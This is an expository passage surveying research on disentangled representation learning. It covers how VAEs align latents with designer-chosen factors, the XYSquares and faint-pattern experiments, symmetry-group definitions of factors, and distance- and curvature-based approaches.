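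Counting pixels suggests why the axes turned. Moving the rectangle one pixel along its long side uncovers 5 pixels and covers 5 new ones, so 10 pixels change. Moving it one pixel along its short side changes 22. Except at the corners, the two movements change different pixels, so their effects are perpendicular as well as unequal, as they were for the wall and ball. By the same calculation as before, axes at 45 degrees to the rectangle's sides would have about 8 per cent more error from noise. The difference is small, but it favours axes along the rectangle's sides whichever way the rectangle points on the canvas.

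In another set of images, Wu and Wang moved the rectangle only horizontally and varied its orientation and range. The latents carried the most information about its position when it was upright, at 90 degrees, and had the longest range. This fits the pixel count, since an upright rectangle changes 22 pixels for each pixel it moves sideways.

A 5 by 5 square would change 10 pixels when moved one pixel along either x or y, and a round blob has no sides. Pixel counts therefore don't explain why the models without labels in the WeLa-VAE experiment learned x and y from round blobs. The independence of x and y is the likelier reason there.

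### Squares that are all equally far apart

If VAEs match the designer's factors because of perceived distances, breaking the link between distances and factors should destroy the match. Michlo and colleagues made the XYSquares dataset to test this. Each image shows a red, a green and a blue square on a black canvas of 64 by 64 pixels. The squares are 8 pixels wide and sit on an 8 by 8 grid, where neighbouring positions touch but don't overlap. The horizontal and vertical positions of the three squares make six factors with eight values each, giving 8⁶ = 262,144 images.

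Moving the red square to any other place on the grid changes 64 red values from full to zero and 64 others from zero to full. An image has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 values, so the perceived distance is 128/12,288 = 0.0104, whether the square has moved one place or seven. Under a loss that compares pixels one by one, the 64 positions are therefore all equally far apart, and the designer's rows and columns fit these distances no better than a random shuffle of the grid would. Michlo and colleagues compare the red square's moves to those of a chess piece, which never stands between two squares of the board.

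They trained a β-VAE and Ada-GVAE on XYSquares and four existing benchmarks. Ada-GVAE has extra help because it trains on pairs of images that usually share some factors, and it averages the latents that seem not to differ between the two. They tried eight values of β with both 9 and 25 latents, and judged each model by its best run. Both models scored much lower on MIG and DCI disentanglement on XYSquares than on the other datasets. When they changed one latent at a time, none of the resulting changes in the XYSquares images matched any of the dataset's six factors.

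The networks' layers process neighbouring pixels together, which could in principle have given the models some information about which positions are close, but it wasn't enough.

Michlo and colleagues then moved the grid positions closer together, one pixel at a time. The table shows how many of an image's values change when one square moves along one axis.

| Spacing | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps |
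|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 4 pixels | 64 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 2 pixels | 32 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| 1 pixel | 16 | 32 | 64 | 112 |

The distances contain no information about order at a spacing of 8 pixels, while at a spacing of 1 every additional step increases the distance. In repeated runs, both models' scores improved as the spacing fell. All eight datasets have the same six factors and the same number of values and images, so the improvement must come from the overlap between pictures. A spacing of 7 is enough to show which positions are adjacent, but it helped little. Michlo and colleagues explain that the noise rarely makes the model confuse a picture with one of the few that overlap it.

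They also found a way to improve the scores without changing the images. They added a second term to the reconstruction loss, which compares blurred versions of the original and redrawn pictures:

L = L_rec(x, x̂) + α · L_rec(blur(x), blur(x̂))

Here x̂ is the redrawn picture and α is 63², or 3,969. The blur replaces each pixel with the average over a 63 by 63 window. After blurring, even squares on opposite sides of the canvas overlap, and closer squares overlap more. The loss keeps the original term because the decoder still has to draw sharp squares. With this loss, both models scored much higher on the original XYSquares.

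A researcher who chooses such a blur already knows that nearby positions should count as similar. *Disentanglement using Vaes resembles distance learning and requires overlapping data*, Michlo's dissertation (2022), shows that a model can learn a suitable loss instead, and proposes a supervised method that trains distances directly. Supervision still requires somebody to supply information about which pictures belong close together, so some of the designer's knowledge still enters the training.

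### Faint patterns that break the match

Michlo and colleagues built XYSquares to defeat pixel losses, and one might doubt that the result applies to ordinary images. Zietlow and colleagues broke the match on dSprites and 3D Shapes with changes that are much harder to see. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a β-VAE several times and keep two runs, one whose latents match the factors well and one with the lowest MIG.
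2. Train another network to produce a faint pattern for each combination of factor values. The pattern should make the pictures easier to redraw from the latents of the poor run and harder to redraw from those of the good run.
3. Add the patterns to all the images and train new models from scratch.

On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), no pixel value changes by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in 3D Shapes. The factors and their values stay the same. As a control, the researchers added random noise within the same limits. The table shows the average MIG over ten runs.

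| Model | dSprites: original | patterns | noise | 3D Shapes: original | patterns | noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On 3D Shapes, the patterns lowered the score of every VAE by more than half, while random noise of the same size did not lower the scores. The dSprites results are less clear, because noise alone lowered some scores considerably, and FactorVAE did worse with noise than with the patterns. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the noise hides minor factors such as orientation, which change few pixels in dSprites.

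PCL (permutation contrastive learning) is the only model in the table that isn't a VAE. It learns from how observations follow one another in time, and its scores hardly changed. The altered images must therefore still contain enough information to recover the factors as well as before, at least for a model trained on them in sequence. SlowVAE also uses the order in time, which in theory is enough to identify the factors. But its score on 3D Shapes fell from 0.53 to 0.13, which suggests that in practice it had been relying on the same pixel structure as the other VAEs.

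Retuning the models mostly didn't help. A much stronger penalty restored some of the scores on 3D Shapes, but mainly in models that had begun to shut down necessary latents. Zietlow and colleagues excluded models with fewer active latents than factors.

This is the best evidence that VAEs owe their success on the benchmarks to a convenient property of the images. One complication is that the added pattern depends on the factor values, and its designers chose it to favour latents that mix them. The altered images therefore do contain something faint that varies with a mixture of factors. A person would ignore it and describe the scene as before, but encoding it can help a model that has to reconstruct every pixel.

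### Subjective factors or a mismatched bias

Michlo and colleagues changed the images and the loss but never the list of factors, and found that a VAE matches the list when perceived distances do. They take this to show that ground-truth factors are subjective, but a failure to match shows only that the model's inductive bias differs from the designer's choice. The designer may still have had good reason to choose those factors over others, since a model can fail to detect a factor that is objective.

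XYSquares is an odd basis for a claim about subjectivity, because few people would object to its factors, which Michlo and colleagues themselves call intuitive to humans. A network can also mix factors that it receives separately. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* reports that networks given x and y as separate inputs, and trained to draw a blob at that position, mixed the two in later layers when the training data were incomplete.

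A more direct test would be to score the same latents against several defensible lists of factors. In XYSquares, the perceived distance between two images is 0.0104 times the number of squares whose positions differ, so it separates the three squares from one another but doesn't distinguish rows from columns. A list with one factor per square, each with 64 positions, would fit these distances exactly. If a VAE kept each square in its own group of latents, it would have followed a reasonable list that differs from the designers'. If it also mixed the squares, it would have followed neither list.

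The fact that a researcher has to choose how to list colour is the better support for Michlo and colleagues' conclusion. Their work on the loss adds to this point, because a pixel-by-pixel loss depends on the same choice. A bluish grey with RGB values of 50, 50 and 52 is almost identical to a reddish grey with values of 52, 50 and 50, and a loss on RGB values puts them close together. But their hues are 120 degrees apart, so if the files stored hue, saturation and value, the same loss could put these two greys farther apart than orange and brown. A VAE trained on those files might then learn different latents from the same pictures, so the choice of colour coordinates can influence what a VAE learns even if nobody lists the factors.

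Mathieu and colleagues call disentanglement a subjective choice of structure, but they argue that noise in the encoder favours smooth and simple representations. What a latent stands for is then not "completely arbitrary", even if it isn't a true factor of the process that made the data. For example, the VAE's axes followed the direction of the rectangle's long side, which anyone can check in the pictures, whatever the labels were. Zietlow and colleagues say it is still an open question whether photographs have similar structure that lines up with the factors people care about.

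## Symmetry and the idea of a natural decomposition

Higgins and colleagues proposed defining factors by the changes a world can undergo, instead of by a designer's labels or the statistics of a dataset. A collection of still pictures doesn't show how the objects in them could change. The idea comes from physics, where researchers study objects by finding which transformations leave some of their properties unchanged. On this definition, horizontal position is a factor because an object can move sideways while its height and colour stay the same. If the world determines which changes are possible, it might also determine the factors.

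### A world of steps and hues

Their main example is a grid world with one object. The object can step up, down, left or right, and its colour can move one step either way around a circle of hues. If it steps off one edge of the grid, it reappears at the opposite edge. With N columns, N rows and N hues, this world has N³ states.

The changes in this world form a group. This is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, where any two done in sequence have the same effect as a single transformation in the set, and each can be undone by a transformation in the set. Transformations with the same overall effect count as the same one, so on a grid with five columns, moving five steps to the right is the same transformation as doing nothing.

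A subgroup is a smaller set that is a group in its own right, such as all the horizontal steps. A group decomposes into subgroups if every transformation is exactly one combination of members, one from each subgroup, and the order in which we apply members of different subgroups makes no difference. The grid world's group decomposes into horizontal steps, vertical steps and colour changes:

G = G_x × G_y × G_c

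Some groups can't be decomposed as one would expect. If you turn a book by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another, it ends up facing a different way than if you make the same turns in the reverse order. Turns about three axes therefore can't be three separate factors on this approach, and the orientation of a solid object has to be a single factor. Designers can't get around this by choosing different labels, because the result would still depend on the order of the turns.

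### What the definition requires

Higgins and colleagues call a representation disentangled "with respect to a particular decomposition" if it splits into independent subspaces, each of which only one subgroup affects. Let w be a state of the world and f(w) its representation, which the encoder computes from a picture of that state. The first requirement is that transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then transforming the representation:

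f(g · w) = g · f(w)

The second is that each subgroup acts on its own part of the representation. For two subgroups:

(g₁, g₂) · (z₁, z₂) = (g₁ · z₁, g₂ · z₂)

A subspace can have several dimensions. For example, a representation could store each column as a point on a circle, using a cosine and a sine. A step to the right rotates this point by 360/N degrees and does not change the numbers for row and hue. Such a code satisfies this definition, but MIG penalizes it, as Carbonneau and colleagues showed in a test with four angles.

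Bengio and colleagues left open whether position is one factor or several. Under this definition, it can be either. The same group also decomposes into G_p × G_c, where G_p contains all changes of position. A representation that mixes rows and columns but keeps colour separate can be disentangled with respect to this decomposition and entangled with respect to the one with three subgroups. Higgins and colleagues see this as an advantage, since different tasks may need different levels of detail.

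Either an RGB or a hue basis satisfies the definition within the colour subspace, because all the colour changes belong to one subgroup. If someone could adjust the red, green and blue light separately, the group would be different, and three colour subspaces would be possible.

They also write that the subspaces for x and y need not line up with the Cartesian coordinates and that any rotation of the axes is acceptable. This is compatible with having separate subgroups for x and y, because the formal definition requires separate subspaces, not separate latents. Suppose one latent stores x + y and the other stores x − y. A step to the right changes both latents by the same amount, so it moves the representation along one diagonal of the latent space. A step up moves it along the other diagonal. Those diagonals are the two subspaces, so the representation is disentangled by this definition,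 although DCI with a linear predictor would score it 0 if the ground-truth factors were listed as x and y.

Rotating the latents is allowed, but treating x + y and x − y as the two subspaces is not, because a horizontal step changes both. In their worked example, Higgins and colleagues mention rotated axes only for the decomposition G_p × G_c, which has a single subgroup for position and so doesn't require splitting position into two subspaces.

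### One group with fifteen decompositions

If we consider only the object's column and hue, with five of each numbered from 0 to 4, the group has 25 transformations. The usual decomposition separates steps to the right from shifts of hue. But we can replace the plain step with a combined move that steps right and shifts the hue by one. Repeating the combined move five times returns the object to its original column and hue, so it generates a subgroup of five transformations, just as a plain step does. The combined move and the hue shift commute, and together they generate the whole group. For example, a plain step to the right is one combined move followed by four hue shifts, since five hue shifts cancel out.

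In the new decomposition, one factor is the column and the other is the hue minus the column (counted around the circle of five). The table follows an object that starts in column 3 with hue 4.

| Transformation | Column, hue | Column, hue minus column |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3, 4 | 3, 1 |
| step right | 4, 4 | 4, 0 |
| shift hue | 3, 0 | 3, 2 |
| step right and shift hue | 4, 0 | 4, 1 |

The number of factors that a move changes depends on which list of factors we use, as with sliding a heart, so we can't reject the combined move for changing two things at once.

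The group has 15 such decompositions in all. Apart from doing nothing, it has 24 transformations, which fall into six subgroups with four each. One subgroup contains the horizontal steps, another contains the hue shifts, and the other four contain different mixtures of the two. Any two of the six subgroups decompose the group, which gives the 15 decompositions.

The same thing happens with position alone. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) uses a grid of two columns and two rows that wraps around. Moving left and moving right have the same effect, as do moving up and moving down, so the group has only four members: do nothing, change column, change row, and change both. Any two of the last three decompose the group, so a diagonal move is as good a basis for a factor as a horizontal one.

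Now suppose the world has three columns and five hues. Repeating the combined move takes the object through all 15 states before it returns to the start. Three repetitions, for example, return it to its original column but shift its hue by three. Any subgroup that contains the combined move is therefore the whole group, and the same is true of every other move that changes both column and hue. So the only way to decompose this group into two parts is into horizontal steps and hue shifts.

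The decomposition is unique because 3 and 5 have no common factor. If the grid had two more columns, the decomposition would no longer be unique, although position and colour would still be related in the same way. Its uniqueness is therefore poor evidence that position and colour are the natural factors of this world.

A factor that people regard as one can also split for arithmetic reasons. With six hues, the colour changes decompose into jumps of two steps and jumps of three, which lead to the opposite hue. This kind of split requires the number of steps in the cycle to have at least two different prime factors, as six does. Higgins and colleagues think any number that isn't prime will do and give four as an example, but a cycle of four has only one subgroup of two members (do nothing and jump two steps), and the split would need two such subgroups.

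A finite group partly determines the list of factors. By the Krull–Schmidt theorem, however we split it into parts that can't be split further, we get the same number of parts with the same structures. The group of five columns and five hues always gives two factors with five values each, but it doesn't determine which transformations those factors stand for.

### Choosing the group

Someone has to decide which transformations belong to a group before decomposing it. For the position of a heart on an endless canvas, one choice is horizontal and vertical shifts. These transformations commute, and the corresponding factors are x and y.

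Another choice is to turn the heart's position about the centre of the canvas and to multiply its distance from the centre. Doubling the distance moves a heart at (3, 4) to (6, 8), and a quarter turn then moves it to (−8, 6). In the reverse order, the heart moves to (−4, 3) and then to (−8, 6). These transformations also commute, and their factors are direction and distance. Together they can move a heart between any two positions other than the centre, where neither has any effect.

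Commutativity therefore doesn't favour either pair, but it does prevent us from mixing them. If the heart at (3, 4) moves one unit to the right and then makes a quarter turn, it ends at (−4, 4), but in the reverse order it ends at (−3, 3). We also can't avoid the choice by including all the transformations, because the group of all slides, turns and scalings of the plane can't be decomposed.

*Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective* reaches a similar result without starting from a group. It treats the data as a manifold (a smooth space that may be curved) and each factor as a flow (a rule for moving along a path from each data point). A set of distinct factors can serve as coordinates around a data point if and only if their flows commute.

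The paper gives the example of sliding a face across a picture and turning it about the picture's centre. If the generator slides the face and then turns it by 45 degrees, increasing the horizontal setting moves the face along a tilted line. If the generator turns a centred face and then slides it, changing the angle setting turns the face about its own nose instead of the picture's centre. Either way, one of the settings doesn't match the intended operation. The dSprites list avoids this problem because its shapes turn about their own centres, which commutes with sliding, so the order of the two operations doesn't matter.

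The theorem can exclude a set of movements, but it doesn't determine which coordinate system to use. In any system, changing the first coordinate and then the second leads to the same point as changing them in the reverse order. This is true of Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates away from the centre, and the curved coordinates that Locatello and colleagues constructed for their impossibility theorem. *Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective* accepts this, calling the choice of a coordinate system "arbitrary" and semantic meaning a matter for the observer.

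Symmetry groups have the same limitation. If someone shuffled the 25 states into a different five-by-five table, as one could reassign the dSprites images, steps along its rows and columns would still commute and generate a group that decomposes. To exclude such a group, Higgins and colleagues need a reason to count only some transformations as symmetries of the world.

### The appeal to the world

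Higgins and colleagues know that a group can have several decompositions. They write that abstract groups often provide no way to tell which ones are useful, and that a decomposition that mixes position and colour is possible but not natural. They then assume that "the structure of the world dictates a certain *natural* decomposition", which agents should be able to discover by acting and observing what stays the same.

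They don't prove this or define "natural". They leave finding a useful decomposition to future work and assume for the rest of the paper that someone has supplied one. This is reasonable because they aimed to define a disentangled representation, not to explain how to find one. But their definition replaces a list of factors with a list of subgroups, and someone still has to write that list.

The strongest argument from symmetry for a natural decomposition comes from physics. By Noether's theorem, every continuous symmetry of the laws of physics corresponds to a conserved quantity. For example, momentum is conserved because the laws are the same everywhere in space, a symmetry that no observer chose. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (Higgins, Racanière and Rezende, 2022) extends the argument to perception. Intelligence evolved in a physical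 world, and the tasks worth solving involve physical objects, so a representation that reflects the world's symmetries should be useful for those tasks.

The physical argument covers fewer factors than the examples do. In the grid world, a symmetry only has to preserve the object's identity, and the 2022 review includes changes of size among its examples. But doubling the size of everything is not a symmetry of the laws of physics, because atoms have a fixed size, and neither is shifting every hue. The laws are also the same in every direction, so even for position they give no reason to choose one pair of perpendicular axes over another.

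Local conditions can supply such a reason. Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent could use gravity to separate vertical from horizontal movement. This distinction doesn't depend on anyone's labels, since a dropped ball falls in the same direction whoever is watching. But gravity provides only part of a list of factors, because it doesn't distinguish between directions within the horizontal plane.

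The 2022 review also reports evidence from monkeys. Researchers showed the same faces to monkeys and a disentangling model, then compared single cells in face-responsive parts of the brain with the model's latents. They found strong one-to-one matches, using a measure that would have fallen if either set of axes had been rotated. In another study, on monkeys solving tasks, the task variables were arranged similarly but rotated relative to individual cells. The first result suggests that a brain and a model can arrive at the same axes without sharing a designer. It could also mean that they share a bias, such as VAEs' preference for axes along which the faces vary by different amounts.

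### What an agent can learn by acting

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that this kind of representation can't be learned from still pictures alone. In one of their examples, an object's colour has three hues. Shifting the hue could turn red into green, green into blue and blue into red in one world, and do the reverse in another. Both worlds can produce exactly the same still pictures, so a learner can't tell from the pictures what a shift does. It needs transitions, each consisting of a picture, an action and the picture that follows.

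The worlds in their proof differ only in the order of the values along each factor, so they all have the same factors. But the argument extends to the factors themselves. In the world with five columns and five hues, an action might move the object right, or move it right and shift its hue. We can't tell these apart from still pictures either, but we can from a single transition.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues then trained models on a simpler world, in which a round agent moves in four directions on a surface that wraps around. Their Forward-VAE predicts the next representation by multiplying the four current latents by a matrix for the action taken. The researchers fixed most entries of each matrix so that horizontal moves could change only the first two latents and vertical moves only the other two. The learned matrices were very close to the ideal ones, with a mean squared difference of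 about 0.0001.

They also tried leaving all the entries free. The model still learned how each action changes the representation, and the changes were still linear, but its latents mixed x and y. Transitions had taught it what the actions do, while the separation in the first experiment had come from the entries that the researchers fixed. (They judged separation by changing one latent at a time, which is stricter than Higgins and colleagues' definition. That definition would accept the mixed latents if a linear change of basis separated x from y.)

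A more recent theorem has a similar gap. In *Equivariance by Contrast*, Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge (2025) train an encoder on pairs of pictures taken before and after an unknown transformation, with several pairs for each transformation. Under their assumptions, including that the transformations act linearly on the true latents, the encoder recovers those latents up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can mix all the latents together, so separating them takes a further step.

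Other methods get the separation from the designer:

- In *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025), a function written in advance specifies which latents each action should leave unchanged, and training penalizes any change in them.
- Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, built a score for the linear version of the definition. For an object turned by known angles, it applies the reverse turn to each picture's representation and measures how far apart the resulting points are. A perfect representation puts them all in the same place. The score needs a known group and decomposition, as does their training method, and they call this "a relatively strong assumption".

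The score from Tonnaer and colleagues depends on a decomposition, much as DCI and MIG depend on a list of factors.

Agents may be able to do without this help. *Disentangled Representation Learning through Unsupervised Symmetry Group Discovery* (Dang-Nhu, Annabi and Argentieri, 2026) presents a method by which an agent works out the group structure of its own actions by trying them, and proves that, under assumptions it calls minimal, the agent can identify the true decomposition of its action group. This is a considerable advance on assuming the decomposition, but the result concerns the actions available to that agent, and another agent in the same world may have different ones.

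Suppose two robots share the world of five columns and five hues. The first can push the object to the right without affecting its colour. The second has a paint-covered arm, so each of its pushes also shifts the hue by one. Both can also shift the hue without moving the object. They can produce the same 25 transformations, since the second robot can move the object without changing its colour by pushing once and then shifting the hue four times. But if each robot looks for factors that its basic actions change one at a time, the first will find column and hue, and the second will find column and hue minus column. Similarly, a machine with two perpendicular rails would find x and y, while one with an arm that turns and extends would find direction and distance.

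Neither robot is mistaken, and an outsider could check both results. By acting, a robot can establish how the world responds to a given set of actions. This is a fact about the world, but agents with different bodies will get different lists of factors from it. To show that the first robot's list is the natural one, someone would need a further argument, perhaps that the painted arm combines two mechanisms that can operate separately.

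Many ordinary actions don't fit into a group. An agent that eats an item can't undo it, so whether the item is still there can't be a factor in a group decomposition, although it is an obvious one to list. Dean and colleagues extend the definition to cover actions that don't form groups. Edges cause a related problem. The grid world wraps around so that every step is possible everywhere, but a dSprites heart at the right edge of its range can't move any further right.

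Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note that an obstacle in their world would break the symmetry nearby but not elsewhere. In *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (2026), Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón argue that many realistic symmetries are local in this way. They replace the group with a groupoid, in which each transformation connects particular states instead of applying everywhere. Their agents learned faster than those using a standard method in large or crowded environments with strong partial symmetries. Even for a single agent, the factors it can change separately can depend on where it is, as when it can move freely in an open room but only forwards and backwards in a corridor.

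## Distances, interventions and other grounds for preferring one list

If the only requirement is that movements commute, sliding a heart is no better a source of factors than turning it about the centre and scaling its distance from there. But sliding also preserves the distances between hearts, which is a reason to prefer it. Two hearts at (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 units apart. They stay 5 units apart if both slide one unit to the right, but end up 10 units apart if both double their distance from the centre. Turning preserves distances too, but a polar list also needs scaling, because turning alone cannot change a heart's distance from the centre.

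On an endless flat canvas, slides are the only movements that preserve all distances, commute with one another and together reach every position. Requiring all three properties rules out polar coordinates and the curved coordinates that Locatello and colleagues constructed for their impossibility theorem. These requirements still allow slides in any two different directions. Even if the directions must be at right angles, x and y have no advantage over the two diagonals, because rotating the axes changes no distance.

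Anyone can measure distances on the canvas without first choosing a list of factors, so these distances are a fairly neutral addition. But a model that receives only pictures has to work with distances between pictures, which may not match distances on the canvas.

### Equal steps in the factors and in the picture

Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, proved that distances between pictures can be enough to recover the factors, given one further assumption about how the factors are distributed. Their main assumption is local isometry, which means that a small change in the factors changes the picture by the same amount, whichever factor changes and whatever its current value. In symbols:

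JᵀJ = I

J has one column per factor, giving the rate at which each pixel changes with that factor, and I is the identity matrix. The columns must therefore be perpendicular and have length 1.

The theorem is less strict than this definition, since it allows the factors to differ from an isometric description by a separate rescaling of each factor, followed by a linear mixture. Recording the logarithm of x instead of x is therefore allowed. But rescaling can't fix polar coordinates, because the effect of changing the direction depends on the distance.

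The method first uses an older algorithm to compare each picture with its nearest neighbours and join these comparisons into one set of coordinates. With enough data, the coordinates match the factors up to a linear map. ICA then chooses the axes, which requires factors that aren't Gaussian. The method thus uses distances to rule out nonlinear mixtures of the factors, and the distribution of factor values to choose among the linear ones.

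Horan and colleagues tested this on images of white squares whose positions filled a square region evenly. The coordinates from the older algorithm mixed x and y, and ICA then separated them. If the positions had filled a diamond instead, the same two steps would have returned the diagonals. So even here the choice of axes comes from the squares' positions, not from the distances.

They also built eight sets of realistic pictures, including faces, cats and kitchens, each with two factors, such as a cat's pose and the colour of its fur. Their method recovered the factors in all eight. On one set of cats, the average correlation between factors and latents was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for an autoencoder. This is good evidence that pixel distances can be informative for more than pictures of white squares. However, each factor was a direction that PCA had found inside an image generator, and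 they sampled the two factors evenly and independently, which suits ICA. They also used 3,000 pictures for only two factors.

Horan and colleagues point out that any smooth set of data has some description that is as close to locally isometric as one likes, so the existence of such a description doesn't show that its coordinates are the right factors. The description still has to match the factors somebody wants, and only experiments can show whether it does.

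### Hue and scale on a cone

Local isometry can also reject factors that almost everyone would list. Gupta and colleagues worked out how much an image changes when an object on a black background changes hue or scale. Changing the hue alters every pixel of the object, so the effect grows with the square root of the object's area. Changing the scale alters only a thin band at the edge, so the effect grows with the square root of the perimeter. If the object becomes four times as wide, the effect of hue quadruples but the effect of scale only doubles.

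Relabelling hue and scale separately cannot remove this difference. In their images, the largest object was twice as wide as the smallest, so the ratio between the two effects should change by a factor of about 1.4. They measured the effect of scale on the rendered images and found that it grew as the width to the power 0.56, close to the 0.5 they had predicted.

If the drawing program instead widens an object's soft edge as the object grows, the effect of scale is constant, while the effect of hue still grows with the object's width. These distances match those of polar coordinates, with hue as the angle and scale as the radius. A rule that rejects polar coordinates for position would then have to reject hue and scale too. Few people would accept that, so local isometry seems too strict a test of what counts as a factor.

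Gupta and colleagues' FactoMap replaces the flat coordinates with a lattice of suitable shape. Each site on the lattice holds a typical picture. During training, the model matches every image to the most similar picture, then makes that picture and its neighbours slightly more like the image. The researchers compared a flat grid, a cylinder and a cone. The cylinder and the cone both have a circular direction for hue, but only the cone's circumference grows with scale. They report that the cone separated hue and scale best.

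This does not prove that the data determine the factors. Gupta and colleagues supply the lattice and its distances, and they deal with only two factors at a time. They chose a cone because they had already worked out how hue and scale affect the picture. Still, an unsuitable lattice produces visible faults. When they used an open line for hue, two almost identical reds ended up at opposite ends, 39 steps apart, whereas on a ring they were one step apart. It is a fact about the pictures that hues form a closed circle, even if somebody chose to list hue as a factor.

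Simon and colleagues use a weaker condition, under which the effects of different factors must be perpendicular but can differ in size. The benchmark lists seem to fit it roughly. When they gave a β-VAE more flexible noise, which removed its preference for perpendicular effects, its DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites.

But the condition is sensitive to details that have little to do with the factors. Hue and scale have perpendicular effects only if all hues are equally strong in pixel values. In HSV they are not, because yellow uses two full channels and red uses only one. Shifting the hue from red towards yellow adds light to the whole object, and enlarging the object adds light at its edge, so the two effects overlap. Gupta and colleagues found this overlap in their own images. If applied strictly, the condition would mean that hue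 and scale are not separate factors in those images, although they would be if the drawing program used equally strong colours.

The tilted rectangle that Wu and Wang moved around a canvas is a similar case, since moving it along its short side changes more than twice as many pixels as moving it along its long side. The x and y axes of the canvas are at right angles, but when the rectangle is tilted by 45 degrees, their effects on the picture, measured in pixels, are about 68 degrees apart. Moving the rectangle along its own two sides does have perpendicular effects, but on a square canvas these directions fail Simon and colleagues' other condition, that every combination of factor values must be possible.

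### What curvature can separate

Curvature can sometimes separate factors without using the distribution of their values. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (Pfau, Higgins and colleagues, 2020) bases a method on this idea, which involves carrying an arrow around a loop without turning it.

Suppose an arrow at the North Pole points towards Greenwich. Someone carries it straight down to the equator, where it points south, then a quarter of the way round the equator, still pointing south, and then straight back up to the pole. The arrow now points 90 degrees away from its original direction. On a flat table, it would return from every loop unchanged. The set of all turns that loops can produce is called the holonomy of the surface.

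In a set of pictures of a toy rabbit, suppose both the rabbit's orientation and the direction of a lamp vary. The possible lamp directions form a sphere, and the rabbit's orientations form a curved three-dimensional space. An arrow represents a small change in the scene. An arrow that represents a change in the lamp alone may point in a different direction after being carried around a loop, but it will still represent a change in the lamp alone.

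In 1952, Georges de Rham proved the converse. If there is a set of directions that never mix with the others, whichever loop we follow, then the space is a product of separate parts, and those directions belong to one of them. (For the whole space, this also requires that every loop can shrink to a point and that no straight path runs into an edge. Without these conditions, it holds only locally.)

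The decomposition is unique for curved parts that can't be split further. The lamp's direction is a single factor of this kind, because carrying a tangent direction around a loop on the sphere can turn it into any other. The theorem therefore doesn't support splitting the lamp's direction into azimuth and elevation. On a flat plane, carrying a direction around any loop leaves it unchanged, so any two perpendicular axes split the plane equally well and the theorem gives no reason to prefer x and y.

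This limits the theorem's use for benchmark lists. A factor that consists of one number forms a line or a circle, which has no curvature of its own. If several such factors combine as a simple product, the result is flat and has no preferred axes. If they combine in another way, the theorem may not separate them. For example, hue and scale form a curved surface under the rates that Gupta and colleagues derived, so by pixel distance they would be one two-dimensional factor.

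Nobody can check every loop, so Pfau and colleagues approximate them with random walks between data points:

1. Join each data point to its nearest neighbours.
2. Apply PCA to the differences between neighbours, to estimate the directions in which the data vary at each point.
3. For each pair of neighbours, find the rotation that best lines up their directions.
4. Spread sets of directions across this network, and look for sets that hardly change.

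The unchanged sets give the number of factors and the number of dimensions in each. With enough data, the method separated products of up to five spheres or spaces of rotations. Pfau and colleagues also tried it on pictures of a rabbit and a dragon. The table shows the average angle between the directions it found and the true ones.

| What the method received | Rabbit | Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| true state of the object and lamp | 1.4° | 1.3° |
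| the same numbers, rotated | 1.4° | 1.3° |
| the same numbers, each stretched at random | 41° | 55° |
| the same numbers, after a random linear map | 81° | 72° |
| coordinates made from the true nearest neighbours | 21° | 18° |
| pixels | 72° | 72° |
| latents of a β-VAE | 74° | 66° |
| chance | 72° | 72° |

With the right distances, the method needs no labels. It works just as well when a rotation mixes the numbers, because rotations preserve distances. A general linear map reduces the result to chance, because changes in the lamp are then no longer perpendicular to changes in the object. Neither the pixels nor the β-VAE provided suitable distances.

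Pfau and colleagues conclude that a source of correct distances is missing. Their theorem and method replace the problem of choosing a list with the problem of choosing a distance, which is progress if the distance comes from somewhere other than the list. But a distance that makes lamp and object perpendicular already treats them as separate, and someone who mixed the two could define another distance that makes the mixtures perpendicular.

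### Labels and pairs

A person who knows which factors are wanted can provide information about them directly, as Margonis and colleagues did when they used rough labels to obtain angle and distance. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what such information guarantees. They assume an oracle, meaning a true generator and encoder whose factors count as correct by definition. Suppose the oracle's factors are size, shape and colour, and latent 1 is meant to be size. They define two properties:

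- Consistency: as long as latent 1 stays fixed, the size stays the same, whatever happens to the other latents.
- Restrictiveness: if only latent 1 changes, then only the size changes.

Latent 1 disentangles size if it is both consistent with size and restricted to it. In the world with five columns and five hues, a latent can be consistent with a factor without being restricted to it. Suppose latent 1 is the column and latent 2 is the hue minus the column. Latent 1 is consistent with the column because fixing it fixes the column. But if latent 1 rises from 3 to 4 while latent 2 stays the same, the hue must change too, so latent 1 is not restricted to the column.

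Shu and colleagues considered three kinds of extra information: labels for some of the factors, pairs of pictures that share a factor's value, and pairs ranked by a factor, such as which of two objects is larger. They proved that each kind guarantees consistency for the factors it covers if the model reproduces the distribution of both the pictures and the extra information. None alone guarantees restrictiveness, so even perfect labels for the column do not determine whether latent 2 is the hue or the hue minus the column.

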